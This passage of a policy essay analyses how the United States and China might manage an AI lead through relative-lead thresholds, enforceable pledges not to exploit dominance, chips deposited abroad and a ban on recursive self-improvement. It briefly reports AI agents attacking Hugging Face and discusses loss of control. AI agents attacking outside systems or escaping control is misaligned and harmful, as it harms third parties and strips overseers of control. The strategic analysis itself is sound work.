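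Events since Mazarr wrote in February 2026 have partly supported him. He expected a series of serious but limited incidents to begin within months, some involving loss of control, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The gap between American and Chinese models has also stayed within its usual range. But he concedes that things could change if a single, profound threshold appeared and one side faced strategic defeat. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast as before makes gradual progress a less safe assumption than it was in February, though it doesn't show that such a threshold is near.

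The plan also keeps a relative measure, since a country has to measure the gap to avoid falling decisively behind. But the country would respond to a growing gap by investing in its own AI instead of attacking, which is sound if it has the chips and researchers to catch up. The promise not to attack is harder to defend when the danger is loss of control, because it removes the threat that might deter a reckless recursion. A government could combine Mazarr's approach with an absolute threshold by limiting the promise to projects below an agreed capability level.

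### Pledges not to exploit a lead

A leader might also persuade its rivals to tolerate a lead by promising not to use it against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who believed this would have much less reason to set a relative-lead threshold.

The main difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that AI may make the leader too powerful to care about the penalty for breaking its promise. In their model, a state with aggressive intentions keeps its promise only if the penalty m is at least as large as V, its gain from dominating the rival. Suppose the United States deposits assets worth 10% of its annual output with a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. If AI then makes the American economy ten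 times larger, the deposit is worth only 1% of annual output, while V may have become much larger.

Spending money to show good intentions does not help. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a war before it becomes dominant, so it would willingly spend the same amount and break its promise later. The amount a state loses has to depend on whether it keeps its promise.

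The promise also has to survive changes of government. If p is the chance that a peaceful leader becomes aggressive, c the cost of a preventive war to the follower and V_B what the follower would lose if the leader trampled it, the follower refrains from attacking only when

p ≤ c/V_B

With the earlier values of 20 and 100, the follower can tolerate a risk p of at most 20%. Suppose each presidential election has a 15% chance of producing a government that would break the promise. The follower could accept the risk from one election, but the risk from two is about 28%, which is too high. Patell and Guest assume that an attack always works. If it works only half the time, as in the earlier examples, the limit rises to 40% and the follower could accept the risk from two elections.

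The 20% limit also shows how much Chinese leaders' doubts about American dominance would help. Suppose they see a 60% chance that AI can bring dominance and, if it can, a 60% chance that the United States will achieve it. The United States would then only have to convince them that the chance of a dominant America trampling them was below about 56%, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.56 is about 20%. If they were certain that the United States would achieve dominance, it would have to convince them that this chance was below 20%. A pledge that was convincing enough now would therefore become less reassuring as a recursion approached and their doubts disappeared.

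Patell and Guest suggest starting with measures that need no new technology, such as more diplomacy, appointing officials known for restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 might not have applied to an AI-enabled first strike, because it covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, and such a strike might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were close.

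Their more speculative ideas would make a promise more binding. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Chips are a better deposit than money because they are likely to remain valuable as AI improves. But a state with overwhelming power might take them back, and Washington is unlikely to accept the arrangement today. Another idea is a penalty that takes effect automatically, like the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, though Iran was much weaker than the countries imposing them.

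Even a perfectly believable pledge would address domination but not loss of control. The two governments could therefore trade one threshold for the other. The follower would give up its relative-lead threshold in return for American pledges backed by chips held abroad, and both would accept a ban on recursion. The ban would also protect the pledges by keeping the leader's power from growing so fast that losing the chips would no longer matter.
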